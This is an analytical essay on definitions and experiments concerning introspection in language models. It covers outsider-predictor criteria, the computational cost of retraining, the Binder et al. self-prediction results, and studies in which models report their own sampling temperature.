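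None of these measurements comes from a model as large as those in *Looking Inward*. Llama 70B has about 170 times as many weights as the largest model in *PolyPythias*, which probably could not answer questions about itself sensibly. In the studies by Fehlauer and by Zhao, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. If that trend continued up to the size of today's chatbots, better models would have fewer facts left to introspect on, however well they could detect their own states. This seems to be another reason not to make variation between runs part of the definition.

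### An outsider with limited computation

The forum reader had also suggested excluding only facts that someone could derive quickly. The slow method takes far more computation than the quick one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use two common rules of thumb. Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, and running it takes about 2 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's weights.

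The "Llama 70B" of *Looking Inward* is Llama 3.1 70B, which has about 70 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta pretrained its models on about 15 trillion tokens. Leaving fine-tuning aside, the two costs are:

Training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

One query of 500 tokens, including the answer: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 500 = 7 × 10¹³ operations

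Retraining the model to find out what it would say thus takes about 90 billion times as much computation as asking it. The number of parameters cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the length of the training text and of the query. Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reports that training the three Llama 3.1 models took a total of 39.3 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would be nearly 4,500 years on a single chip.

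Even retraining reliably gives the right answer only if the outsider also has the noise, including the rounding errors of the original hardware. Otherwise it produces a sibling of M1. In the example with 620 As and 380 Bs, two models picked at random agree only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²), so a single sibling predicts M1's answer less well than always guessing A, which is right 62% of the time. The outsider would have to retrain many times to discover that A is the more common answer.

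Classical information theory does not account for the computation needed to derive one thing from another, which is why the reader's argument looks so decisive when written as H(F | D, s) = 0. Finzi and colleagues think this is a general defect of the theory. Their example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. By the classical measures it learned little or nothing, since everything it ended up with follows from that short description, and they think this is "clearly missing the mark". The forum objection about M1's knowledge of itself rests on much the same reasoning.

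Cryptography provides a sharper example, the pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random key into a much longer string of digits. The key fixes every digit, so the string contains no more Shannon entropy than the key. Yet if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no program without the key can predict the next digit appreciably better than chance in a realistic amount of time. Finzi and colleagues define a time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable to an observer with limited time, and prove that it is close to the maximum for such a string. The information an observer has can therefore fully determine a fact that the observer cannot feasibly compute. In the terms of the emergence debate, a definition that limits computation requires only weak emergence.

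Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a measure that fits this case. They start from an intercepted message in code. By Shannon's measure it contains a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can't use any of it. So they first fix a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use, and define the observer's uncertainty as that of the best predictor in the family:

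H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the true outcome y after seeing x, and "inf" means the lowest value the family can reach or approach. The usable information X provides about Y is the drop in this uncertainty, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X). If V includes every possible predictor, the measure becomes Shannon's. With a more limited V, computation can create usable information, as when someone decrypts the message.

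Xu and colleagues developed the measure for other problems in machine learning, so applying it to introspection here is an extrapolation. Let Y be the fact F about M1, and let X be the data, together with the noise if the outsider has it. If V includes a predictor that can retrain M1 exactly, the uncertainty is 0. If V includes only predictors that need far less computation than that, they may be unable to work out even which answer is more common, and may do no better than even odds, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. In the example where models predict themselves with 90% accuracy, M1's own report adds about half a bit of information for an outsider who knows the shares of A and B but not the noise, and none for an outsider who can rebuild M1. Introspection measured this way is a matter of degree and always relative to a certain kind of outsider, whereas the original definition gives only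 a yes or a no.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a single-case version of this measure in a different context. It compares the probability of the true outcome with and without the information, and it can be negative. Suppose M1 would answer A and correctly reports this. An outsider who knows the shares and the 90% accuracy should raise the probability of A from 62% to about 94%, a gain of about 0.6 bits. If M1 would answer A but reports B, the probability falls to about 15%, a loss of about 2 bits. This version can score a single report, but a lucky guess would get the same score as real access.

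Limiting the outsider's computation avoids the odd results of the noise-based reading. A model could then introspect on a fact that is the same in every run, as long as the outsider could not discover it within the limit. But someone has to set the limit, and it could fall anywhere between the computation needed for one query and the computation needed for training, which is 90 billion times as much. A later proposal sets it relative to the computation the model itself uses. With a fixed limit, better hardware or a cleverer method could turn introspective knowledge into ordinary inference without any change in the model.

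Showing that no shortcut exists is also very hard. An outsider might train a far smaller model on the same data and extrapolate from it. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the internal representations of small models developed much as those of larger ones did, although predicting individual answers would take more than this. Even in cryptography, the claim that no shortcut exists is a well-tested conjecture. For language models, finding a way to predict a fact with little computation would refute the claim that it is out of reach, but failed attempts only make the claim more plausible.

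The definition must also restrict what the outsider can access, because anyone with M1's weights can answer the question by running the model once. A commenter on the forum post made a similar point, that the tasks become trivial if a model may call itself. A workable definition would therefore need both a limit on computation and the restriction to the training data.

### One named predictor

Binder and colleagues' experiments in effect use the narrowest option, in which the outsider is one particular model fine-tuned on one particular set of examples. This makes the question easy to test. In Xu and colleagues' terms, V shrinks to the predictors one can get by fine-tuning, say, GPT-4o on examples of M1's behaviour.

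The same framework shows why M2's failure does not prove non-derivability, a limit the published paper acknowledges in a footnote. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family of predictors can never increase the uncertainty, so the uncertainty that remains for M2 is only an upper bound.

M2 sees examples of M1's behaviour instead of its full training data, which is partly an advantage. The examples depend on the noise as well as the data, so they are evidence about which possible model M1 is. Suppose the 620 models that answer A are also more likely than the rest to choose the cautious option in some other question. If M2 has seen M1 choose cautiously, it can predict A with more than 62% confidence, which is better than an unlimited reasoner could do from the pretraining data alone. M2 therefore has evidence that this reasoner lacks, although it doesn't have the full training data.

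M1 can therefore beat M2 on a fact that the training data fully determine. Perhaps every model that Meta could have trained on the Llama data would complete "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd", and GPT-4o misses this because OpenAI trained it on different text. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the general problem that when two models differ in their data or in how they learn, those differences may let one predict itself better than the other predicts it, without introspection.

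In the forum thread, the researchers did not always keep these standards apart. One wrote that the facts in their tests "aren't implied by the training data", because M2 still predicted M1 poorly after fine-tuning on M1's data, even with more examples. This researcher was inferring that all predictors would fail because a few did. Another, more cautious, noted that a model may have no privileged access to patterns in its own behaviour, because another model with the same observations could learn them too. Such patterns interested this researcher only where the other model would need "large and diverse datasets (that are hard to construct)". This standard again concerns the resources a predictor needs, but the scarce resource is examples rather than computation. One practical way to check any claim that M1 knows more about itself than M2 does is therefore to give M2 more examples, or replace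 it with a better predictor, and see whether the gap closes.

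## Testing a model against a stronger predictor

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a given question correctly. To test whether the estimates reflected a model's own knowledge or only the difficulty of the question, they compared two models, A and B, with the same architecture and 12 billion weights each but different pretraining text. On 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average estimate was 46% and B's was 41%. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. The estimates carried only a little information about the particular model.

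Next, they trained a copy of each model to predict which questions A gets right, and another copy of each to predict the same for B. They scored each copy by roughly the chance that it rates a question the target gets right above one the target gets wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both models scored 0.863 at predicting A. B scored 0.872 at predicting itself, and A scored 0.846 at predicting B. Kadavath and colleagues called these results "mixed but encouraging".

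The pattern makes sense if B is the slightly better learner and each model has a small advantage in predicting itself. The two effects would cancel for target A and add for target B. Solving for them gives about 0.013 each. The example shows why it helps to test a pair of models in both directions, as Binder and colleagues did two years later with much larger models and a wider range of questions.

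### The cross-prediction experiment

Binder and colleagues proceed in five steps.

1. They give M1 prompts from six sets and record its object-level behaviour at temperature 0. The prompts ask M1 to complete a sentence from Wikipedia, continue a list of countries or colours, answer a science question, or choose between two options in a dilemma about wealth or power.
2. They turn each output into a question about one of its properties. If M1 continues "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", the question asks what the second character of its response to that prompt would be, and the right answer is "o".
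3. They fine-tune M1 on about 30,000 of these questions and answers.
4. They fine-tune M2 on the same number and mix of questions, with answers taken from M1's behaviour. Step 3 slightly changes how M1 behaves, so they use the behaviour of the fine-tuned M1, which should give M2 a small advantage.
5. They ask both models about M1's behaviour on six new sets of prompts, which include lists of animals, sentences from stories, exam questions and dilemmas about short-term gain or survival.

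The properties are the first, second or third character or word of the output, whether it starts with a vowel, whether it is an even number, whether it is one of certain listed options, and whether it fits a description such as "wealth-seeking". The researchers ask about properties because a model could answer "What would your output be?" by ignoring the question and responding to the prompt inside it. One researcher reported in the forum thread that GPT-3.5 can reproduce its own output fairly well in this way but has trouble extracting a property of it.

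The models have to answer without written reasoning, so they must settle on the animal and find its second letter before they output anything. If a model could write "Lion" first, finding the letter would be trivial. The researchers compare the results with a baseline, the accuracy of always giving M1's most common answer to that type of question. If M1 continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, someone who always guesses "even" is right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the prompt.

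### Results

Llama 70B predicts its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, fine-tuned to predict Llama, does so 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicts itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicts GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4 also predicts itself better than GPT-4o predicts it. GPT-3.5 has an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points, which disappears on new prompts from the training sets.

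The same calculation as for A and B gives a self-prediction advantage of about 15 points for Llama and GPT-4o. It also suggests that GPT-4o is no better than Llama at this task in general, and perhaps 2 points worse, although it is more capable by most measures. This matters because the criterion relies on M2 being stronger, and greater general capability does not seem to make a model better at predicting other models.

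Accuracy varies widely across the properties included in the averages. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicts whether its answer would be among certain options 92% of the time and the first word of its output about 62% of the time, but the second word 15% and the third 9%. Llama's accuracy falls from 67% for the first word to 12% for the second and 6% for the third. In earlier experiments, most models failed to beat the baseline on properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story, the number of words in a response, or whether a film review would be positive.

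The training also had little effect on other kinds of self-knowledge. The researchers compared GPT-4o after self-prediction training with a control version trained on similar tasks that required no introspection. On a broad test of models' knowledge of themselves and their situation, the two versions scored 0.48 and 0.49. The self-prediction version did much better on one part of the test (0.41 against 0.26), but that part closely resembles its training.

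All the target models date from 2023 and 2024, and the GPT-3.5 result suggests that a model's generation matters. One of the researchers said in the forum thread that if they had done the project a year earlier, they would have found nothing that looked like introspection. These figures therefore don't show how today's models would do. Later comparisons, on other tasks, disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's own explanations help predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds no self-prediction advantage in two models with 8 billion parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the results on privileged access mixed.

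### Controls

To test whether M2 just needed more examples, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on between 1,000 and 30,000 samples of Llama's behaviour. Its accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.2% by 10,000 samples, then levelled off. With GPT-4 as the target, accuracy levelled off at 36.2%, compared with 49.6% when GPT-4 predicted itself. With all 30,000 samples, GPT-4o reached 35.1% on Llama, somewhat higher than in the main comparison, which would reduce Llama's advantage from 17 points to 13. The plateau is good evidence that more samples of this kind would not close the gap, but M2 might still do better with a different kind of information.

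The wording of the questions might also have handicapped M2. They ask what "you" would output, but for M2 the correct answer is what another model would output. A commenter raised this in October 2024, and one of the researchers replied that they had assumed it would not matter after so many samples but had not tested it. For the published paper, they replaced "you" with "another model" when training GPT-4o to predict GPT-4. Accuracy went from 34.9% to 35.7%, still far below GPT-4's 48.6%.

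Self-prediction training may also make M1 easier to predict instead of better at predicting. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found this in one test. Self-reports became more accurate after fine-tuning, but so did a prediction that simply averaged the behaviour of other models, because fine-tuning had made the model's behaviour more typical. This is probably a minor problem for the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, because M2 also learns from the fine-tuned M1 and would benefit too. It is a bigger problem for comparisons of M1 before and after training, such as the rise in GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%.

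#### Calibration

The training answers come from sampling at temperature 0, so they contain only M1's most likely output. The researchers tested whether M1 could still predict how often it would give each answer at temperature 1. Suppose a model asked for an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked for the second character of its response, a perfectly calibrated model would answer "a" 70% of the time, because "cat" and "bat" both have "a" as their second character.

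The researchers sampled 20 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and measured the average gap, in percentage points, between how often a property occurred and how often the model predicted it. When Llama predicted the second character of its own responses, its gap was 23.0 points before training and 8.7 after. GPT-4o trained to predict Llama had a gap of 21.3. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did on all four properties tested, but Llama's results were less consistent. On the ethical dilemmas, Llama's gap when predicting itself was 25.3 points, larger than GPT-4o's 19.5 when predicting Llama and slightly larger than Llama's own 24.8 before training.

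Binder and colleagues take good calibration as a sign that M1 uses information about itself that was not in its training samples. That seems right, since M2 had the same type of samples and usually did worse. But a commenter pointed out that a model need not represent its own distribution of answers to be well calibrated. Someone with a black box that returns random whole numbers can learn how often each last digit occurs by running the box many times and recording the last digits, without knowing how it works. Similarly, if M1 picks an answer at random each time it is asked the question and then extracts the second letter, its predictions will have the right frequencies over many samples, even if no single prediction contains information about how likely the alternatives were.

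#### Changed behaviour

In the other main experiment, the researchers changed M1's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 object-level responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. They then checked whether GPT-4o's predictions matched its old or new behaviour on new prompts where its response had changed. The predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%. For GPT-4, the figures were 33.6% and 12.2%. After the researchers adjusted for GPT-4o's behaviour becoming more uniform, its figures were similar, at 36.3% and 21.3%.

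Llama's result was weaker. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 30.4% of the time and its old behaviour 19.5%, and on two properties they matched the old behaviour more often. For the third character, the difference was small, 13.7% for the new behaviour and 16.8% for the old. When Llama had to say whether its choice would be among certain options, its predictions matched the new behaviour 30.4% of the time and the old 69.6%. These questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would match each about half the time. Llama was evidently still describing its old behaviour. The researchers also found that models lost the ability to predict themselves when fine-tuned on many more than 1,000 samples.

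The GPT results make it unlikely that those models rely on a fixed description of themselves memorised during training, because such a description would have gone out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers trained them on a fixed set of explanations while their behaviour drifted, and afterwards the models' explanations fitted their new behaviour better than their original behaviour.

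This experiment has no M2, so it does not apply the stronger-predictor criterion. The researchers argue that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way on unseen prompts. That is plausible, but they did not test whether an outsider who had seen both sets of samples could predict the changes.

### The experiment and the criterion

Clause 2 of the criterion requires a stronger model that has M1's training data. The experiment departs from it on both points.

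M2 had about 30,000 samples of M1's behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that it did not have the training data. Most of the samples contain only one property of what M1 wrote, not the text itself. The sample about "Early in 1931, the", for example, shows only that the second character is "i", which would fit "Kingdom", "winter" or "first". A question about the first word may reveal the whole answer if M1 responds with one animal or country, but thousands of the samples contain only a letter, a "yes" or a "no". An outsider trying to understand M1 would surely ask for the full outputs.

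M2 was also the stronger model in only some of the pairs. GPT-4o predicting Llama meets this part of the criterion, as does either of them predicting GPT-3.5, but Llama predicting GPT-4o does not. A commenter objected to this mix and would have preferred one predictor much stronger than all the targets. The researchers had a good reason to reverse the pairs, which was to show that a difference in general ability cannot explain the advantage. But GPT-4o was the most capable model in the study, so no test of it meets the criterion as written.

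A model that comes close was available in 2024. Meta had pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of its series, on the same text as Llama 70B. If the 405B model had been M2, it would have been stronger than M1 and trained on the same pretraining data, as clause 2 requires. It might also have behaved much more like M1 than GPT-4o does. Binder and colleagues chose similarly capable models that behave differently on the tasks, which makes a gap easier to detect but also more likely to exist.

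Finally, the criterion applies to single facts, but the experiment's results are averages. If all questions count equally, Llama was right and GPT-4o wrong on between 16.7% (48.5 − 31.8) and 48.5% of them, and these questions satisfy both clauses. Some of Llama's answers to them were lucky guesses, but we can't tell which from the averages. GPT-4o may also have correctly answered some questions about Llama that Llama got wrong.

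### Whether M1 only answers a rephrased question

One commenter thought it obvious that a model would predict its own outputs better than a separate model could. The commenter argued that asking "What would you say if someone asked you this?" is hardly different from asking the question itself, so the model would do much the same thing in both cases. As an analogy, the commenter imagined splitting some data at random into two halves and fitting a linear regression and a logistic regression to each. The two linear regressions would probably resemble each other more than either would resemble a logistic one, but nobody would conclude that linear regression is introspective because it "predicts itself" better than another method predicts it.

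One of the researchers replied that models do poorly at these questions before fine-tuning, but should do well immediately if the hypothetical were just a rephrasing. Without training, GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour less accurately than Llama predicted it, and only GPT-4o beat the baseline, narrowly. A second commenter, who saw only ordinary two-step reasoning in these tasks, answered that models may do badly before training because they try something more complicated and get confused.

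The published paper's treatment of refusals weakens the researchers' reply. Models without the fine-tuning refuse about half of the hypothetical questions, saying, for example, that a language model cannot predict what it would have said. The researchers count each refusal as a wrong answer. If Llama, for example, refused half the questions, its overall accuracy of 26.4% before training would mean that it got about 53% of the others right, which is higher than its accuracy after training. The paper's figure for refusals covers several models, so this is only an illustration, but part of the improvement probably comes from models learning to answer at all.

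The researchers also pointed out that the model answers the direct question with "Honduras" and the hypothetical one with a single letter, so it can't just ignore the words "if you were asked". The second commenter replied that two-step reasoning would still be enough, and a researcher then agreed that those words don't matter and that the property is the important part.

#### Self-simulation

The researchers' own conjecture, self-simulation, also has two steps. The model's earlier layers would process "Near the summits of Mount" as if nothing else had been asked, and arrive at "Fuji". Later layers would then take the second letter, "u". Both steps would happen in one forward pass, a single run through the layers that produces one token.

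The conjecture fits the sharp drop after the first word. A forward pass computes scores for the next token only. The first few letters of an output usually belong to its first token, so the model can compute them in one pass. To compute the second word, it would normally have to produce the first and then run again. Film reviews and main characters come many tokens later. However, the researchers did not look inside the models for the two steps. A commenter suggested a more direct test, which would compare the activations during the direct question with those during the hypothetical one.

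The second commenter argued that the failures on longer outputs count against introspection in a more interesting sense. Someone who knows they hate slasher films can infer that they would give one a bad review without imagining watching it. A model with similar self-knowledge should be able to predict the tone of its review without composing it, but these models mostly could not.

One of the researchers defended self-simulation as a way of learning about oneself. People can find out whether their values are consequentialist by imagining themselves at the lever in the trolley problem, where they can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, and considering what they would do. The comparison suits a question about seeking wealth better than one about the second letter of "Fuji".

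Later papers have mostly treated self-simulation as partly introspective. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) sets two conditions for introspection, privileged access and second-order computation. It accepts that self-simulation meets the first, because nobody can recover the simulated response from the prompt alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the self-prediction advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, but does not treat the advantage as demonstrating explicit awareness of the model's own processing.

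#### What the external predictors learned

If fine-tuning teaches a model to answer the question and then extract a property, it should teach M2 to do the same. M2 would then work out its own answer to "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and take the letter from that answer. It would be right about M1 whenever the two models' answers share the property, even if it had learned nothing about M1.

The appendix to Binder and colleagues' published paper has the figures needed to check this. The researchers compared every model's predictions with every model's actual behaviour, averaged over tasks and properties. The comparison includes nine models that they had fine-tuned to predict another model. The table shows the six in which the predictor was GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Llama.

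| Predictor (M2) | Trained to predict | Predictions match that model's behaviour | Predictions match M2's own behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 32% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 46% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 37% | 45% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 42% | 53% |

In all nine cases, the predictions matched the predictor's own behaviour after fine-tuning better than the behaviour of the model it had been trained on. After training on about 30,000 samples of GPT-3.5's behaviour, Llama predicted its own behaviour almost as accurately as it did after training on samples of its own. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama matched GPT-4o's behaviour before fine-tuning only 32% of the time, so the predictions reflect the model as it is after fine-tuning.

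The most natural explanation is that M2 mostly predicts its own behaviour instead of M1's. This would account for the plateau, because more samples do not help a model that is not learning how M1 behaves. It would also account for the small effect of changing the pronoun, if M2 keeps predicting its own behaviour whichever pronoun the question uses. This explanation supports the researchers in one way, because if a model's predictions track its current behaviour even when the training samples describe another model, that connection can hardly come from the samples.

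But it also makes M2 a poor stand-in for an outsider. M2's failure points to privileged access in M1 only if M2 made good use of the evidence about M1. If M2 was largely reporting its own answers, the gap between the two models mainly measures how differently they behave, as the regression analogy suggests. A better test would need an M2 that cannot easily answer the questions itself, or one that has learned to disregard its own answer when that answer poorly predicts M1's.

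### How the verdict depends on the predictor

In the same comparison, GPT-4o's advantage in predicting itself depends on which model is used as M2. GPT-4o predicts its own behavior with about 50% accuracy, compared with 42% for GPT-4, 37% for Llama and 32% for GPT-3.5. Its advantage is therefore about 8, 13 or 18 points. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* responds to this problem by controlling for how similar two models' predictions are.

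Clause 2 refers to "a stronger language model", which leaves open whether only one such model must fail or all of them must. If one is enough, the criterion is very easy to meet, because for almost any fact about how M1 completes a sentence, someone could find a stronger model, trained on other text, that gets it wrong. A model that had memorised a list of its own past outputs might pass against an M2 that had the same list but used it less well.

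If the criterion requires every stronger model to fail, no model can meet it. Someone could make an exact copy of M1 and improve it at chess, for example, until it counts as stronger, while leaving its other answers unchanged. The copy could report anything that M1 can report about its own behaviour. The same is true of a copy made by repeating M1's training with the same data and noise, which brings back the objection that everything about a model can be derived.

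A copy of M1 could be excluded on the grounds that it is not an outsider. This would be plausible for people, since a perfect duplicate of someone with a headache has a headache of its own and is not observing anybody else's. The criterion would then have to specify how different M2 must be, and models can differ from M1 by any degree, from an exact copy to an unrelated model. In between are a copy with slightly more fine-tuning, a model trained the same way from another random seed, and a larger model trained on the same text. Binder and colleagues state in a footnote that M2's failure proves nothing about derivability, but this does not settle where in this range M2 should be.

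The choice of M2 can also disqualify reports that M1 seems to have reached by introspection. Suppose Llama simulates itself, arrives at "Kingdom of Nejd", and correctly reports the letter "i". If GPT-4o would complete the sentence the same way, it also reports "i", and Llama's report no longer counts as introspective, even though Llama did the same thing as on the questions where GPT-4o failed. When the researchers increased GPT-4o's training from 1,000 samples to 10,000, its accuracy at predicting Llama rose by 4.4 points. By the criterion, some of Llama's self-knowledge may then have stopped being introspective, although Llama had not changed.

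## Reports of sampling temperature and the outsider with equal computation

In June 2025, Comșa and Shanahan proposed that a language model's report about itself is introspective if it is accurate and a causal link runs from the internal state or mechanism it describes to the report. This definition doesn't require a comparison with an outsider, so a report can be introspective even if another model can report the same fact just as accurately.

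They call the definition "lightweight" because it drops the traditional requirements that a mind be directly present to itself and have privileged access to its own states. The definition fits inferential accounts of human introspection, on which a woman is introspecting when she infers from her repeated drives across town for Thai food that she likes it. They write of "internal" rather than "mental" states to avoid implying consciousness, and they consider only models that probably have not been trained on introspective tasks.

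Gemini's six-step account of writing a poem about elephants doesn't meet this definition because it lacks the causal link. Comșa and Shanahan grant that some of the steps, read charitably, could match real events in the model. "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to activations that represent those characteristics, and the rhyme in the first couplet did influence the later lines, since the model generates each token from the ones before it. But they think the list is most likely an imitation of human poets and could match such events by coincidence.

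### Gemini's estimates of its temperature

The report Comșa and Shanahan accept is about sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks the next token. Nothing in a human mind corresponds directly to it, so a model can't produce a correct report just by imitating people's descriptions of themselves. They used Gemini Pro 1.0 because its output varied more with temperature than that of the newer 1.5 Pro, and they ran it at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 2.

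When simply asked for an estimate, Gemini usually denied having a temperature, and in some replies it confused the term with body temperature. After being told that it was a language model and did have a temperature, it described its temperature at 0.5 as "relatively low", on the grounds that its responses had been consistent and accurate. At 1.5 it gave a rambling reply that again denied having the parameter. This pair of replies is weak evidence of a causal link, because a model that answers "low" at every setting would also be right at 0.5.

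For a third prompt, the model had to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect on whether its temperature was high or low given that sentence, and finish with HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, the model reasoned about the sentence, and that reasoning led to the answer. They acknowledge that the model was sometimes wrong, but they did not measure how often.

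#### Why the training data cannot contain the answer

The operator sets the temperature when the model runs, after training has ended. Suppose the operator tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and 1.5. Someone who knew the training data, the method and all the training noise could rebuild the model exactly and still have no idea how the coin landed:

H(temperature | D, s) = 1 bit

The objection that training data and noise determine everything about a model applies only to facts that the model's weights determine. The weights do not determine sampling temperature, so a correct report of it meets the requirement of strict non-derivability, and the model needs no mysterious ability to make one.

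However, anyone who reads the elephant sentence about relentless hordes can guess that the temperature was high. Taken literally, the one-sentence definition in *Looking Inward* would count Gemini's answer as introspective even though any reader could have given it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls that definition too weak because it does not exclude what a model can infer by reading its own output. The appendix to the published version of *Looking Inward* partly answers this criticism by treating the model's current context like its training data, so an outsider may also use the elephant sentence.

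#### Text that another model could have written

Comșa and Shanahan anticipated a related problem. A model's only record of a conversation is the text in its context window, and a different model given that text would carry on as if it had written it. They tried to reduce the problem by having Gemini write the sentence and the estimate in a single response.

Kind (2025), in *Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection*, uses a thought experiment to show that the problem remains. A model is running at a high temperature, but somebody has already written most of its response, including the plain sentence about the largest land animals and the reasoning towards "low". This text leads the model to add the only missing word, LOW, which is wrong. At a low temperature, the same text would have led it to the same answer, which would have been right.

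Kind suspects that no report of temperature could avoid this. The program applies the temperature only when it draws a token from the finished scores, so given the same text, the model's activations are the same at 0.5 as at 1.5. The setting can influence them only through the tokens it has already helped select. Kind would therefore require that models in different internal states give different, correct, one-token answers to the same prompt, and suggests testing learned habits instead of temperature. For example, a model fine-tuned to end its sentences with an ellipsis would have to name that habit. The answer would again be derivable from training data, because anyone who had seen the fine-tuning examples could give it too, although Kind does stipulate that it must not be a direct product of the fine-tuning.

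### A definition based on computational cost

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that the lightweight definition counts too much as introspection. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report, but intuitively the person has not introspected. Comșa and Shanahan add that a report should rest on internal activity at the time of reporting, which might exclude a reading taken during sleep but would not exclude one from a thermometer still under the person's tongue.

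Song and colleagues also have a practical objection. Introspection would be valuable because it would let people learn about a model without an external evaluator. If the model can only do what an evaluator could do with the same text, asking the model has no advantage.

They propose that introspection is any process that yields information about an AI's internal states and is "more reliable than any process with equal or lower computational cost" that is available to a third party "without special knowledge of the situation". If R is the reliability of a process and C its computational cost, a process p is introspective when

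R(p) > R(q) for every third-party process q with C(q) ≤ C(p)

A model that judges its temperature from its own sentence does not meet the definition of introspection, because an outsider can prompt the model and judge the sentence with no more computation. A model that somehow read its temperature from its internal configuration would meet the definition if an outsider needed a computationally intensive probe to find out the same thing. A report that is right only 60% of the time could count, provided that no outsider does as well with the same computation.

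Song and colleagues add some qualifications in footnotes. Cost means the amount of computation, so slow or expensive hardware makes no difference. One might also want to exclude very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron, even if the model can find it quickly. Comșa and Shanahan suggested that a model could write and assess its text in a hidden monologue, but Song and colleagues answer that this would have no practical benefit, since a third party could still learn the temperature by prompting the model.

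The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists Song and colleagues' paper for 2026 with the same abstract as in August 2025. The abstract defines introspection more loosely than the body of the preprint does. It requires a process more reliable than "one" that uses equal or less computation, where the body says "any", and it omits the phrase about special knowledge. Read literally, "one" would let a model pass by beating a single bad predictor, which is also a weakness of the stronger-predictor criterion, so the version with "any" is the one worth testing.

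### Crazy and factual sentences

Song and colleagues tested the temperature reports in two studies in June 2025. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the Gemini models from the original paper were no longer available.

Study 1 used nine versions of the elephant prompt, each requesting a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures known mainly from the game World of Warcraft). The study ran each version three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 runs per model.

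All four models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a crazy sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence. The topic mattered less, though three of the four reported high temperatures more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models seem to have judged how odd the sentence was, which depended far more on the prompt than on the actual temperature.

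This result is awkward even for the lightweight definition. If a model answers HIGH to the "crazy" prompt at both 0.5 and 1.5, its temperature does not cause the answer, even when the answer is true. Song and colleagues conclude more cautiously that any causal sensitivity is not robust enough to give the reliability that more standard definitions of introspection would require.

Study 2 compared the models with outsiders. The researchers took the sentences generated at temperatures up to 0.5 or from 1.5 upwards, and had all four models judge whether each came from a low or a high temperature. The judging model saw the sentence and the kind of sentence the prompt had asked for. The researchers then compared three accuracies:

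- self-reflection, where a model writes a sentence and judges its own temperature in the same response
- within-model prediction, where a model judges a sentence that it wrote in a separate conversation
- across-model prediction, where it judges a sentence by one of the other models

The models did no better than chance at either self-reflection or prediction, and self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction. Song and colleagues conclude that the models have no privileged access to their temperature and instead rely on general knowledge of what high- and low-temperature text looks like.

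The evidence against reliable temperature reports is good, but the comparison with outsiders is less informative. When everybody is at chance, equal scores do not show that an outsider can learn what the model knows, because nobody has shown any knowledge. The design also made low scores likely. Half the temperatures in Study 2 are high and half are low, so a model that always answers HIGH for crazy sentences and LOW for factual ones is right half the time on both. Even perfect judgement of the remaining third would bring its total to only

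(50% + 50% + 100%) / 3 ≈ 67%

Later accounts have overlooked this. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) write in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the experiments show an outside model can infer the temperature from the prompt and the sentence. Accuracy was at chance level, so the experiments do not support that claim.

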